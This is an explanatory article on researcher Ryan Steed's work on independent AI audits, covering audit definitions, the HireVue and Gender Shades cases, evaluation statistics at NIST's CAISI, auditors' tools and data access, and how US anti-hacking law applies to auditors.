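# Ryan Steed on independent third-party AI audits and the policies they need

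## Ryan Steed's work and what he means by an AI audit

An AI audit is an assessment of a particular AI system by people outside the team that built it, meant to hold someone accountable for what the system does. It could lead to a fix, a recall, a fine or a ban. Finance, healthcare and food safety have long had routine audits. Audits came later to AI, and people in the field still disagree about who should conduct them and what a company has to show auditors.

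Ryan Steed is a researcher in machine learning and public policy. He wrote two of the largest studies of AI auditing with Abeba Birhane, Victor Ojewale, Briana Vecchione and Deborah Raji, one on what audits achieve and one on the tools auditors use. He shares the positions in those papers with his co-authors. Since 2025 he has also worked on test methods inside the US government. The papers from that job are agency documents about measurement, not his personal case for outside auditors.

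### Career

Steed studied computational economics at George Washington University, according to *Ryan Steed*, Facebook Research's profile for a fellowship he held in 2022. On his website, he writes that he later did a doctorate in machine learning and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University under Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studies privacy. He defended it in May 2025. Much of his other research is also about privacy, especially differential privacy, which adds noise to published statistics so that nobody can pick out an individual.

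The auditing papers cover the same subject as a project at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser. In February 2022 Raji, then a Mozilla fellow, announced the Open Source Audit Tooling initiative. She wanted to find out what tools and resources auditors need, and how to get people to build them. She complained that auditors were improvising, mostly in isolation and with little money.

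After his doctorate, Steed became an AI Policy Fellow at the Princeton Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence. The job advert, Princeton University's *AI Policy Fellow*, offered technical researchers a year inside a federal or state agency, where their work could include researching auditing and supporting AI evaluations. According to Princeton University's *AI Lab Policy Fellows Seminar*, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy co-sponsored a seminar by the fellows, but the fellowship belongs to the AI Lab.

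His placement began in August 2025 at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the US standards institute NIST that tests AI models. NIST's staff page, *Ryan Steed (Assoc)* (2025), lists him as a research scientist on the Applied Systems team. He was apparently still there in March 2026, when *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) marked four co-authors, but not Steed, with an asterisk for having left NIST. The fellowship lasts one year with possible extensions, so his term would have ended in August 2026 unless Princeton renewed it.

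### The definition, part by part

In their survey *AI auditing: The Broken Bus on the Road to AI Accountability*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment that measures an identified target against stated expectations. Its purpose, explicit or not, must be accountability.

Independence here means only that the assessors work separately from the engineers who built the system. A team inside the same company qualifies if it is far enough removed from those engineers, or if its process is distinct from the engineering process. Since an in-house audit can still be an audit, the argument for outside auditors can't rest on the definition alone.

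An audit must have a specific, identifiable target. A model that researchers train themselves to make a general point does not count. Ideally the target is already in use on real people, but a widely used open-source model or dataset may stand in for a product that outsiders cannot inspect. For example, auditors of Proctorio, an exam-monitoring product, tested OpenCV, the open-source vision software it uses.

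Auditors need to state the expectations they judge a system against, which may be laws or moral claims about how such a system ought to behave. The accountability condition mostly determines which academic papers count as audits. Birhane and colleagues excluded many abstract studies of fairness, performance or safety because they had no link to a judgement with consequences for anyone, but included work that never used the word "audit". They applied this filter to computing conference papers from 2018 to 2022 and kept 341.

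They also divide the work of an audit into four stages, which a made-up CV-screening tool can illustrate.

1. **Harms discovery.** The auditors work out what harm to look for and who suffers it. Complaints from rejected applicants might suggest that women are losing out.
2. **Standards identification.** They settle what the tool has to live up to. This can be as vague as a list of AI principles or as exact as the four-fifths rule in US hiring, under which the selection rate for any group should reach at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group.
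3. **Performance analysis.** They run the test. If the tool passes 50 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women, the ratio is 0.70 and the tool falls short.
4. **Communication and advocacy.** They take the result to people who can act on it, perhaps a regulator or the public, perhaps the company's own lawyers.

Not every audit goes through all four, and an audit can happen before release, during a limited release or long after the product is in wide use. The survey includes advocacy among an auditor's tasks, which few accountants would do. Including it makes more sense given the survey's finding that only some AI audits have their intended consequences.

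### Who counts as an outsider

Three groups of people test AI systems. The developer's own staff do what is often called first-party evaluation. Hired auditors are outside firms under contract to the company whose system they examine. External auditors, such as journalists, academics, civil society groups and regulators, have no contract with the company.

Birhane and colleagues count anyone with a contractual relationship to the audit target as an internal auditor, so a hired firm falls into the same category as the company's employees. Internal auditors, in their account, typically try to limit the company's liability and check compliance. External auditors choose which systems to audit based on the concerns of the people they represent. But they struggle to get the information they need, have no legal protection, and may face retaliation from the company or attacks on their methods after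 they publish.

Lawmakers use the words differently. Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms to undergo audits by auditors it calls independent, but Birhane and colleagues cite those auditors as an example of *internal* ones. The usual label in American policy writing is "third-party", which can also cover firms that the company picks. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that safety claims for AI rest on companies' own evaluations or on "company-selected vendors for third-party assessments".

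Raji's tooling project distinguished internal from external auditors even less strictly. In its glossary, internal auditors are "often" employees or contractors, and external auditors "often" have no formal contract. They differ mainly in aim: the internal auditor wants to validate procedures and reduce liability, while the external one wants a material change such as a recall or a new policy. Some readers could therefore call a consulting firm internal while others call the same firm, doing the same job, independent or third-party. A law that requires a "third-party audit" may not require one that Steed and his co-authors would call external.

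The contract test is also awkward to apply when a government selects and pays the auditor in a mandatory audit. Birhane and colleagues allow that this might happen, but they still discuss that auditor under the internal heading. An auditor whom the company neither chose nor paid seems to me...

closer to an outsider than to a consultant on retainer, whichever heading it falls under.

### A worked example: stereotypes in image models

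One of Steed's early papers fits the definition but predates it. In *Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases*, Steed and Caliskan (2020) tested whether image models that learn from unlabelled web pictures pick up social stereotypes. Aylin Caliskan had already helped devise a similar test for words. The two models they examined, OpenAI's iGPT and Google's SimCLRv2, are from the summer of 2020, so the results are dated.

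The test borrows from psychology. In an Implicit Association Test, people sort words or pictures at speed, and psychologists infer a bias when someone pairs, say, flowers with pleasant things faster than insects. A model has no comparable reaction time. It does turn each picture into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and two pictures that the model treats as alike get lists that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity (cos) measures how closely they line up. For each picture *w*, Steed and Caliskan took its average similarity to one set of pictures *A*, such as offices, and subtracted its average similarity to another set *B*, such as families:

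s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

They then compared the average of *s* for pictures of men (*X*) with the average for pictures of women (*Y*), and divided by the spread across all the pictures:

d = (mean of s over X − mean of s over Y) / standard deviation of s over X and Y together

A *d* of zero means no difference, and by convention 0.8 is large. To check whether the gap could be due to chance, they shuffled the pictures of men and women into random groups of equal size many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produced a larger gap than the real one.

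In a test with 40 pictures of each sex, both models placed men closer to careers and women closer to family (*d* = 0.62 in iGPT and 0.74 in SimCLRv2). Both also placed pictures of White people closer to tools and pictures of Black people closer to weapons (0.86 and 1.38). Lighter skin was associated with pleasantness in iGPT (1.26) but not in SimCLRv2. Of the 15 human biases they tested for, 8 appeared in at least one model.

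That count includes the weapons test twice, once with the original pictures and once with modern ones. Steed and Caliskan also accepted results at p < 0.1, a loose threshold, and when they ran the test on random groupings, it gave false positives 10.3% of the time at that threshold. At that rate, running fifteen tests on each of two models would produce about three false positives. But all eight biases had a p-value of about 0.02 or lower in at least one model, so chance is unlikely to explain most of them. The nonsignificant results are harder to interpret. The test of attitudes to Black and White Americans found nothing significant, but it used only six pictures per group, too few to rule out bias in a model.

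Steed and Caliskan tested these models instead of a product that makes decisions about people because their method needs the embeddings from inside the model, and outsiders could get those only from models whose developers had released them. The product they had in mind was HireVue, which had used similar technology to assess job candidates on video. They tested a smaller iGPT that handles images of 32 by 32 pixels, because OpenAI had not released the largest one. Birhane and colleagues later cited the study as a case where an open model stood in for closed ones, and wrote that researchers afterwards found similar problems in commercial products. But a vendor can easily reply that its own version is different, and the study could not establish that HireVue had treated any candidate unfairly.

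Caliskan and Steed made the argument to policymakers in September 2022, in Brookings' *Managing the risks of inevitably biased visual artificial intelligence systems*. They led with an experiment in which they gave iGPT a person's face and had it fill in the rest of the picture. For women's faces, 52% of the completions had a bikini or a low-cut top. For men's faces, 7% had revealing clothes and 42% had a suit or other career clothing.

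They wanted governments to rule out unacceptable uses of AI and to require extra checks on high-risk products, as the EU's draft AI Act then proposed. They also wanted a standard process for improving models, so that developers could issue safety updates and recalls. They pointed out that there is no standard way to record when, where and how AI is deployed, so flawed models stay in use long after their developers have updated or deleted the originals. In a short passage on audits, they wrote that third-party audits and impact assessments "could also play a major role", but that third-party audits with a real expectation of accountability were rare. They did not say whether a firm paid by the company it audits would count as a third party.

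### Measurement at CAISI

Steed's government work concerns the third stage of an audit, the test. In December 2025, Keller, Steed and Bergman published a list of open questions in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* on behalf of CAISI's Applied Systems team. They start from the premise that many evaluators do not say precisely what they have measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. They take no position on who should do the testing.

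Keller and colleagues give the most space to validity. A developer may claim that a model is good at mathematical reasoning when the test measured only how often it got maths problems right. They ask how evaluators can establish construct validity, meaning that the measurement supports the claim. They also ask how well tests before release predict what happens afterwards, and how to tell when a model's training data included the test questions. On uncertainty and reporting, they note that some evaluators publish scores without error bars or leave out details readers need to judge the claim. A score may also lack a human baseline, so readers can't tell whether a diagnostic tool beats a doctor.

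Their last group of questions, on field testing, covers how to measure what a system changes once people use it and how to involve those people in the assessment. CAISI held three workshops on monitoring in spring 2025, before Steed arrived. In total, about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies attended. Rao and colleagues combined the workshop notes with a review of 87 papers. Participants reported a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and poor visibility into what happens inside other companies' applications. One participant said, "It's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how."

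*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) addresses uncertainty more fully. The paper, of which Steed is the third author, distinguishes two meanings of a test score. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on one fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions that the set represents. The best estimate of both may be the same number, but the error bars differ.

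Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model always gets 70 right, always gets 20 wrong, and has a 50% chance of getting each of the other 10 right. Its expected score is 75%.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, so only the ten coin flips can change the score between runs. Each flip has a variance of 0.25, for a total of 2.5, and the square root of 2.5 is about 1.6 questions. The standard error is therefore 1.6 percentage points, and a 95% interval runs from roughly 72% to 78%.

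For generalized accuracy, the 100 questions are a sample, and another hundred from the same subject might contain more hard ones. The usual formula accounts for this by dividing the standard deviation of the individual scores by the square root of the number of questions. Here that is 0.433 / 10, or 4.3 points, and the interval runs from about 66% to 84%.

If a rule required the model to get at least 70% right, this run would show that it passes on these 100 questions, but not whether it would pass on the subject as a whole. Asking every question ten times would cut the standard error for these questions to 0.5 points, but the standard error for the whole subject only to 4.1, because repetition doesn't reduce the error that comes from the choice of questions. Asking four times as many questions, once each, would cut the standard error for the whole subject to about 2.2.

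NIST notes in *New Report*, its summary of the work, that the usual formula gives valid error bars for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. Keller and colleagues also tested 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks using a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each AI model's ability. This method gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy but required more assumptions about the data, some of which the evaluator can check. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider set.

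The method can also distinguish kinds of failure that an average hides. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the tables, the models tended to give consistent results when a question was repeated, and their errors were concentrated on particular questions. On the logic problems, they were more erratic and might get a question right once and wrong the next time.

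## Why in-house evaluation is not enough

Better measurement helps anyone who tests a model, but someone still has to choose tests that might embarrass the company, publish the results and get the faults fixed. Steed and his co-authors doubt that a company's own staff, or the firms it hires, can reliably do all of that. They argue that nobody should rely on a company's own tests alone, not that companies should stop testing their products. Much of this reasoning comes from *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji, Xu and colleagues.

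### Insiders and hired auditors

A company's own testers see a system before the public does and can sometimes stop it. Amazon dropped a hiring algorithm in 2018 after an internal review found that it discriminated against women, as Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues recount in *Who Audits the Auditors?*. But companies rarely publish such reviews or say whether they followed the reviewers' advice.

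Staff testers also depend on the company they criticise. Birhane and colleagues write that these testers may fail to persuade their managers, face censorship or retaliation, or narrow their question until the answer means little. According to Raji and colleagues, Google dismissed researchers from its internal AI team and blocked them from publishing criticism of large language models, which later turned out to be central to its product plans.

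Even without pressure, insiders tend to look for the problems that matter to customers and regulators. A company that makes policing software listens to the police, who buy it, but the people the police watch don't use the software and may want something quite different from it.

Hiring an outside firm solves only part of the problem, because the client can still decide whether an audit happens and who reads it. Cathy O'Neil, who runs an auditing firm, told The Markup in *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021) that she most often lost jobs because company lawyers feared losing "plausible deniability" if she found a problem they couldn't fix. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing firm, said she had turned down clients who demanded to review her findings before publication.

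Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed 152 people who work on or around AI audits, 56 of whom had taken part in one. Of the 43 auditors they asked for a link to their audit process, seven supplied documentation and four supplied results. Several of the others cited client confidentiality. Half of the external auditors said they always disclosed their results, though only eleven answered the survey. Most auditors (80%) had recommended changes that were not made. That figure combines insiders, hired firms and outsiders, so it doesn't show whether companies listen to outsiders more than to the rest.

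Professional firms do not always run good tests either. Srba (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, found that audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act were inconsistent and lacked methods that could assess complex algorithms.

A weak audit can be worse than none if it makes a bad product look safe, a problem critics call audit washing. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (2026), a study of software that interprets DNA evidence, adds that a badly designed auditing standard can contribute to this problem. An auditor may comply with the standard and gain credibility from it without achieving what its creators wanted.

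### The HireVue audit

The usual example of a hired audit gone wrong is the one commissioned by HireVue, a company that assesses job candidates on video. In 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, complained about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission. HireVue later hired O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA) to do the audit. In January 2021 HireVue put out a press release quoting ORCAA's finding that the company's predictions "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues".

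ORCAA looked at one use of HireVue's software, a hiring test for early-career candidates. It interviewed HireVue's staff, customers, job candidates and fairness experts, and listed concerns for the company to address. It did not examine the code or the training data. ORCAA warned in its report that this was "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms", as HR Brew noted in *What does an audit for bias in automated hiring tech really mean* (2022).

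The audit did find problems. Minority candidates were more likely to give very short answers, which the software struggled to score and disproportionately sent to human reviewers. ORCAA also told the company to investigate how the software treated different accents. In *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, Kahn (2021) thought other businesses should follow HireVue's example, since the alternative to such software is human judgement, which may be just as arbitrary.

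Critics objected mainly to what HireVue did with the report. Liz O'Sullivan, co-founder of the AI monitoring company Arthur, told The Markup that HireVue was "undermining the legitimacy of the whole field" by using the report as marketing. At first, readers had to sign a legal agreement to see the eight-page report, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

It is less clear than critics suggest who narrowed the audit's scope. Birhane and colleagues write that HireVue defined it. HireVue's chief data scientist, Lindsey Zuloaga, told The Markup that ORCAA had asked to focus on a single use and that HireVue had not limited ORCAA's access in any way. O'Neil, who could have confirmed or denied this, said she could not comment on the audit.

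The audit probably didn't cause the biggest change to the product, the end of facial analysis, either. HireVue announced in 2020 that it had stopped using facial expressions, and according to the audit report, it had decided on the phase-out before ORCAA began. Birhane and colleagues list the change among those HireVue announced after the audit, though they attribute those changes to the 2019 complaint. HireVue gave up little by dropping facial analysis. Zuloaga told Kahn that in most cases nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power.

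### Gender Shades and the power of naming companies

External auditors can choose what to audit and publish what they find. The best evidence that publishing works comes from a 2018 audit called Gender Shades. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that classify faces as male or female. They used photos of members of parliament, with similar numbers of men and women and of lighter and darker faces. They ran the test in May 2017, sent the results to the companies that December without naming any of them, and published the names in February 2018.

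In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini ran the same test again. All three companies had released new versions. The gap between the highest and lowest group error rates had fallen from 34.4 percentage points to 16.7 at IBM, from 20.8 to 1.5 at Microsoft and from 33.7 to 3.6 at Face++. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, the group with the most errors. They also tested products from two companies that the first audit had left out, Amazon and a smaller firm, Kairos. Amazon's product misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, while neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men.

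Amazon and Kairos are not a reliable control group because nobody had tested them in 2017. They may have been improving too, from a worse start. Buolamwini was also judging the effect of her own audit, although error rates leave less room for interpretation than most measures of impact.

The fixes were also narrow. When NIST later tested whether 189 facial recognition algorithms could tell if two photos showed the same person, it found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm. IBM tried to diversify its data with photos from Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a facial recognition dataset.

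Publishing doesn't always work, because companies can ignore external auditors or attack their methods, and auditors without inside access often have little to answer with. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), an external audit of Uber's pay and pricing, notes that outsiders often have to rely on behaviour they can observe publicly. Companies can also borrow an outsider's credibility. Raji and colleagues cite Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy "according to the ACLU's facial recognition accuracy methodology", referring to the American Civil Liberties Union, a civil rights group. The claim did not address the legal trouble over how Clearview had collected its photos.

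### Lessons from older kinds of audit

Other industries have had decades to learn how audits fail. Raji and colleagues compared how audit systems in fields such as finance, healthcare and environmental protection pick their targets, keep auditors independent, give them access, train them and follow up on their findings.

The strongest evidence concerns who picks and pays the auditor. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a common fund paid them than when the inspected firm did. Car owners who can choose their own inspector tend to choose a lenient one. Emissions-testing garages that had more chances to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that should have failed. In nearly 17,000 supplier audits, inspectors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before.

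The evidence for some remedies is weaker. Research on making financial auditors rotate between clients is mixed, because an auditor who knows a company well may be more lenient but also understands it better. Studies of licensing for accountants and dentists mostly found no improvement in quality.

The proposals in *Outsider Oversight* follow from this evidence:

- **An oversight board.** The model is the US board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned consulting fees from the company. An AI board could set rules of conduct, discipline auditors who break them and stop auditors from selling other services to the companies they audit.
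- **Independent selection or payment.** A regulator or accreditation body would choose the auditor, or a central fund would pay.
- **Incident reporting.** A national system would collect complaints about algorithms, much as the US Food and Drug Administration collects reports of side effects, so that auditors could start with the products that draw the most complaints.
- **A registry of results.** Auditors would file every report, and the public or vetted applicants could see at least a summary. A company could then no longer bury a bad one.

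Raji had already proposed the board and the incident system in 2021, along with a right for certified auditors to access company data. She suggested that the Federal Trade Commission could run the scheme, according to Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* (2021).

Raji and colleagues admit that their evidence is selective and mostly American, and that the remedies may depend on one another. For example, access might be worth little to an auditor who isn't independent. I would add that the randomised trial compared two ways of paying professional auditors.

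 It is good evidence for changing who pays them, and weaker evidence for relying on journalists or academics, who have no contract at all.

### What the survey of AI audits found

Steed's main contribution to the argument is a survey of the results of AI audits, conducted with Birhane and colleagues. For the academic half, they read through the proceedings of smaller computing conferences and searched two larger libraries for titles containing words such as "audit", "bias" or "fairness". They kept 341 papers, 337 of which had abstracts they could analyse.

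| Type of paper | Abstracts | Mention accountability |
|---|---|---|
| Audits of a product, model or algorithm | 212 | 29 (14%) |
| Audits of a dataset | 46 | 4 (9%) |
| Audits of a system's whole setting | 15 | 5 (33%) |
| Papers about auditing | 64 | 18 (28%) |

An ecosystem audit (the survey's term) covers a system's whole setting, including the people around it. In one such audit, researchers held workshops on child welfare algorithms with front-line workers and affected families.

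Birhane and colleagues conclude that academics often stop at measurement and seldom demand specific changes. Many prominent papers also have co-authors from large technology companies who are examining their own employer's systems. From these findings, *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) argues that auditors should explain why they are assessing a system and what they hope to achieve, as well as how they will test it.

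The word counts are weak support for that conclusion. The 33% is five papers out of fifteen, and two fewer would have made it 20%. Work also had to aim at accountability to count as an audit, so the counts show only how many abstracts contain the word "accountability".

Outside academia the survey covers six kinds of auditor and credits them with very different results.

| Auditors | Examples studied | Results the survey credits to them |
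|---|---|---|
| Journalists | ProPublica, The Markup | A US Justice Department settlement that made Facebook drop a tool for targeting housing ads; the end of a liver transplant algorithm that favoured rich, urban patients |
| Civil society | Six groups, including the ACLU | A court order against algorithmic welfare cuts for people with developmental disabilities in Idaho |
| Government | UK Information Commissioner's Office, NIST | A £12.7 million fine for TikTok over children's data; nothing specific from NIST's audits |
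| Law firms | Foxglove, AWO, Luminos.Law | The end of a UK visa algorithm and the reversal of an exam-grading one, both after Foxglove campaigns; little visible from the other two firms' commercial work |
| Consultancies | ORCAA, Eticas, BABL AI | Some indirect influence on White House AI policy from ORCAA; unclear or unstated for the others |
| Companies' published audits | Google, Facebook | Some changes to a Google product; promises from Facebook |

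Birhane and colleagues rate the journalists' audits as the most consequential. Foxglove, the law firm that has achieved the most, is a non-profit that represents people who say an algorithm has harmed them, while AWO and Luminos.Law sell compliance services. Auditors seem to achieve more when the audit target isn't their client.

### How far the survey supports the argument

The survey can't establish that, because it covers well-known organisations, such as "two of the most prominent outlets" in journalism, and an outlet usually becomes prominent because some of its investigations had results. The survey doesn't count the investigations that had no results. Its account of Foxglove relies mainly on the "Who We Are" and "News" pages of Foxglove's website, where a campaigning organisation would put its victories.

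When a hired auditor working confidentially finds a fault before release and the client quietly fixes it, outsiders see neither the fault nor the fix. Luminos.Law advertises much of its work as "privileged and confidential", so the lack of recorded impact could mean it has had many successes or none. The survey also counts media coverage as impact, and journalists get that just by publishing.

Some of the credited results are weaker than the survey suggests. It says that the Information Commissioner's Office fined Clearview AI £17 million, but it cites an announcement of only a provisional view. It also says that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, won a student's lawsuit against Proctorio. The group's own headline called the outcome a settlement, and the dispute was over copyright claims.

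Above all, the evidence lacks a comparison group. Foxglove's victories came through legal challenges and public campaigns, and nobody can say how much the audit work contributed. To isolate the auditor's effect, researchers would need to compare similar systems examined by different kinds of auditor, counting failures as well as successes.

Working with the audit target has also gone well in some cases. The Dutch agency that pays student grants used an algorithm from 2012 to 2023 to help decide whose grants to check. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) describes how the agency gave external auditors its data and documents. The auditors found that the algorithm discriminated, and the people affected obtained redress.

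Birhane and colleagues themselves say that an audit's target, goal and scope, and how auditors communicate the results, can matter much more to its impact than what type of auditor conducts it or when. An audit that names a company and lists the changes it should make gives campaigners something to demand. Critics thought ORCAA's report on HireVue was too general to do this. But a very specific audit can miss the larger question of whether a technology should be used at all, as when a company makes its facial recognition more accurate and the police keep using it.

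This concession weakens the case for outside auditors less than it might seem, because a contract often determines the things that Birhane and colleagues say matter, including what the auditor may examine and who may read the report. A law could change those terms without banning the contract by requiring that a regulator set the scope and that the report be published.

Birhane and colleagues mention harms that no auditor can assess, such as the chilling effect of surveillance and the concentration of corporate power. A face recognition system that worked equally well on everyone could still frighten people away from a protest, and testing its accuracy would not reveal that. The researchers think campaigners against such harms will probably need moral or rights-based arguments instead of audits.

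## What external auditors need: access, legal protection, standards and shared tools

An auditor without a contract is free to choose what to test and publish, but has to find the data, the lawyers and the money alone. To learn what auditors lack, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues held 27 interviews with 35 practitioners from 24 organisations for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024). They also catalogued the audit tools they could find. They define a tool as almost anything an auditor might use, including checklists and incident databases as well as software.

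### The tool catalogue

The 2024 preprint lists 390 tools, and the version published in 2025 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, lists 435. The counts below come from the preprint, whose summary table and text give slightly different numbers. Each column adds up to more than 390, presumably because some tools belong to more than one stage.

| Stage | Example | Tools (summary table) | Tools (running text) |
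|---|---|---|---|
| Harms discovery | AI Incident Database, a collection of reported harms | 45 | 43 |
| Standards identification and management | Microsoft's AI Fairness Checklist | 194 | 184 |
| Transparency infrastructure | Google's AI Test Kitchen, which lets outsiders try a model | 13 | 12 |
| Data collection | Selenium, which automates a web browser | 43 | 42 |
| Performance analysis | Fairlearn, which tests a model for fairness | 126 | 116 |
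| Audit communication | Google's Facets, which visualises datasets | 2 | 2 |
| Advocacy | Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, for people fighting algorithmic benefit cuts | 14 | 13 |

Ojewale and colleagues count everything from standards to performance analysis as evaluation. They found about six times as many tools for evaluation as for finding harms, communicating results and advocacy combined. That ratio depends on their broad definition, which includes 75 statements of principle that don't test anything. If only performance analysis tools count as evaluation, the ratio falls to about two to one.

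The number of tools is also only a rough guide to what auditors need, because programmers can easily package and share a fairness metric, while a campaign depends mostly on meetings, phone calls and lawyers. Still, the researchers' choice of where to look probably doesn't explain the gap. After collecting the first 148 tools, they searched hardest in the categories with the fewest tools and stopped only when they found nothing new. But they searched in English and assume they missed tools from outside the West.

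The interviews are good evidence that a problem exists, but only weakly indicate how common it is. The researchers started with people they knew and followed referrals. They held 22 of the interviews in North America and five in Europe. Eight or nine of the 35 participants were government staff who shared a single interview, and only two worked for news organisations. Several of the most striking remarks about access and legal risk come from one journalist.

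External auditors must first find systems to audit, which is hard because companies and agencies often don't announce where they use AI. Incident databases help, but they mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports. Several interviewees wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their AI systems, including the model version, the expected users and the results of past audits. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider requiring standard incident reports from companies and government agencies.

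### Getting the data

Access to data was among the obstacles that interviewees raised most often. External auditors mostly get theirs in one of three ways.

A company may run an interface for researchers, usually an application programming interface (API), through which a researcher's program can request data or send test inputs. This is convenient, but the company can change the terms. Reddit began charging for its API, and one interviewee called Twitter's new prices "astronomical". Companies that vet applicants often ask what they intend to test, which gives the companies advance notice of the audit. Companies also decide what information to leave out, and interviewees complained that they weren't told how a company had sampled its data or which version of a model the data came from. For-profit companies built nine of the twelve tools of this kind.

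Scraping, in which a program visits web pages as a user would and copies what they show, needs no permission. Auditors may combine it with "sock puppets", fake accounts that are identical except for, say, gender, to see whether the site treats them differently. The journalist said that scrapers "break all the time" and take a huge amount of work to keep running.

In data donation, volunteers install a tool that copies what a platform shows them and sends it to researchers. Mozilla used this method to study YouTube's recommendations. It captures what real people see, but the volunteers may not be typical users.

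Once auditors get the data, they still have the tedious work of interpreting it, and the catalogue contains no tool for that. A government auditor estimated that 90% of the work was figuring out what the tables and columns meant and whether it made sense to join them.

The interviewees disagreed about how much access to ask for. A civil society auditor wanted a way to force companies to hand over data, because the people companies let in are usually those "willing to say nice things". Someone at a start-up wanted an independent public archive that anyone could build on. The journalist thought inside access "can actually be a trap", because a visitor sees so little from inside. Outsiders can study a system's outputs, which are what affect people's lives.

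Yet the same journalist wanted an "inspectability API", a standard interface that platforms would have to provide. Researchers could use it to try different user profiles and locations and compare what each one gets. The two positions are compatible because the interface would show outputs, not the algorithm. Researchers could do openly what they now do with sock puppets. But the platform would still run the interface, and the journalist also said that platforms required to provide API access had always found a way to make it useless for accountability. A platform could treat test profiles differently from real users, and nobody would notice without scraped or donated data to compare. These risks support Ojewale and colleagues' recommendation that policymakers keep company-controlled tools from becoming the only means of access.

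How much access an auditor needs also depends on the question. Gender Shades needed only the products' outputs, while Steed and Caliskan's test for stereotypes needed data from inside the model. Outputs can show that a system treats two groups differently, but they often can't show why.

### Ad Observer and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

In 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers who were auditing its advertising algorithm with a data donation tool called Ad Observer. Facebook controlled the accounts, so it didn't need to go to court to do this. Ojewale and colleagues recount that Facebook first implied that a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission required the shutdown, then backtracked after the commission called that inaccurate.

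Facebook's explanation used the word "unauthorized" several times, the key term in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. The Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It also allows civil lawsuits, as Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*.

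Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor who breaks a platform's terms of service may be criminally liable under the Act. They cite *Sandvig v. Barr* (which they date to 2019), in which the American Civil Liberties Union sued to let researchers create fake accounts. The outcome of the case, which they omit, undercuts their claim.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia decided *Sandvig v. Barr* in March 2020. Two computer scientists, Christopher Wilson and Alan Mislove, planned to post fake jobs and fake job seekers on hiring websites to test whether race, gender or age affected the rankings. They would label each one as fake, but the sites' terms still banned false information. Judge John Bates ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms is not in itself a crime under the Act. He reasoned that terms of service are long and changeable, and that enforcing them through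 criminal law could turn every website into "its own criminal jurisdiction". He held that a person accesses a computer without authorisation only by getting past an "authentication gate", such as a password check. Because the planned research would not violate the Act, he dismissed the case as moot and did not rule on the free speech question.

In his ruling, Bates did not decide whether researchers may use a real business's details to get into the employers' side of a hiring site, as Wilson had once done. The decision also does not bind courts outside the District of Columbia, as the law firm ZwillGen points out in *DC Court Ruling Reduces Webscraping Risk* (2020).

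A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the U.S. Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly. The case concerned a police officer who had looked up a licence plate record for an improper purpose. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Court rejected the government's interpretation, which would have let terms of service and similar policies determine who was liable. The Court asked instead whether the person could access the information at all.

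The Supreme Court left open, in a footnote highlighted by an analysis on the legal site Lawfare, whether only technical barriers count as gates or whether contract terms can too. The Electronic Privacy Information Center warned, in *Supreme Court Rules Officer’s Improper Access to License Plate Record*, that terms banning particular people or groups might still be enforceable. An auditor who returns under a different name after a platform has banned them by name therefore looks more legally exposed than someone who only broke the platform's rules. Scraping pages that anyone can see is safer. A federal appeals court found in the hiQ case that "without authorization" does not apply to public websites, according to a summary by the law firm Proskauer.

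In May 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice also announced a policy against charging good-faith security research, which it defined as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw or vulnerability. A hiring algorithm's bias against women isn't a security flaw in that sense, so auditors looking for discrimination may get more protection from another part of the policy. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), prosecutors will not bring charges in most cases where someone only went beyond what a contract permitted. But the department can change its policy, and the policy doesn't stop a company from suing.

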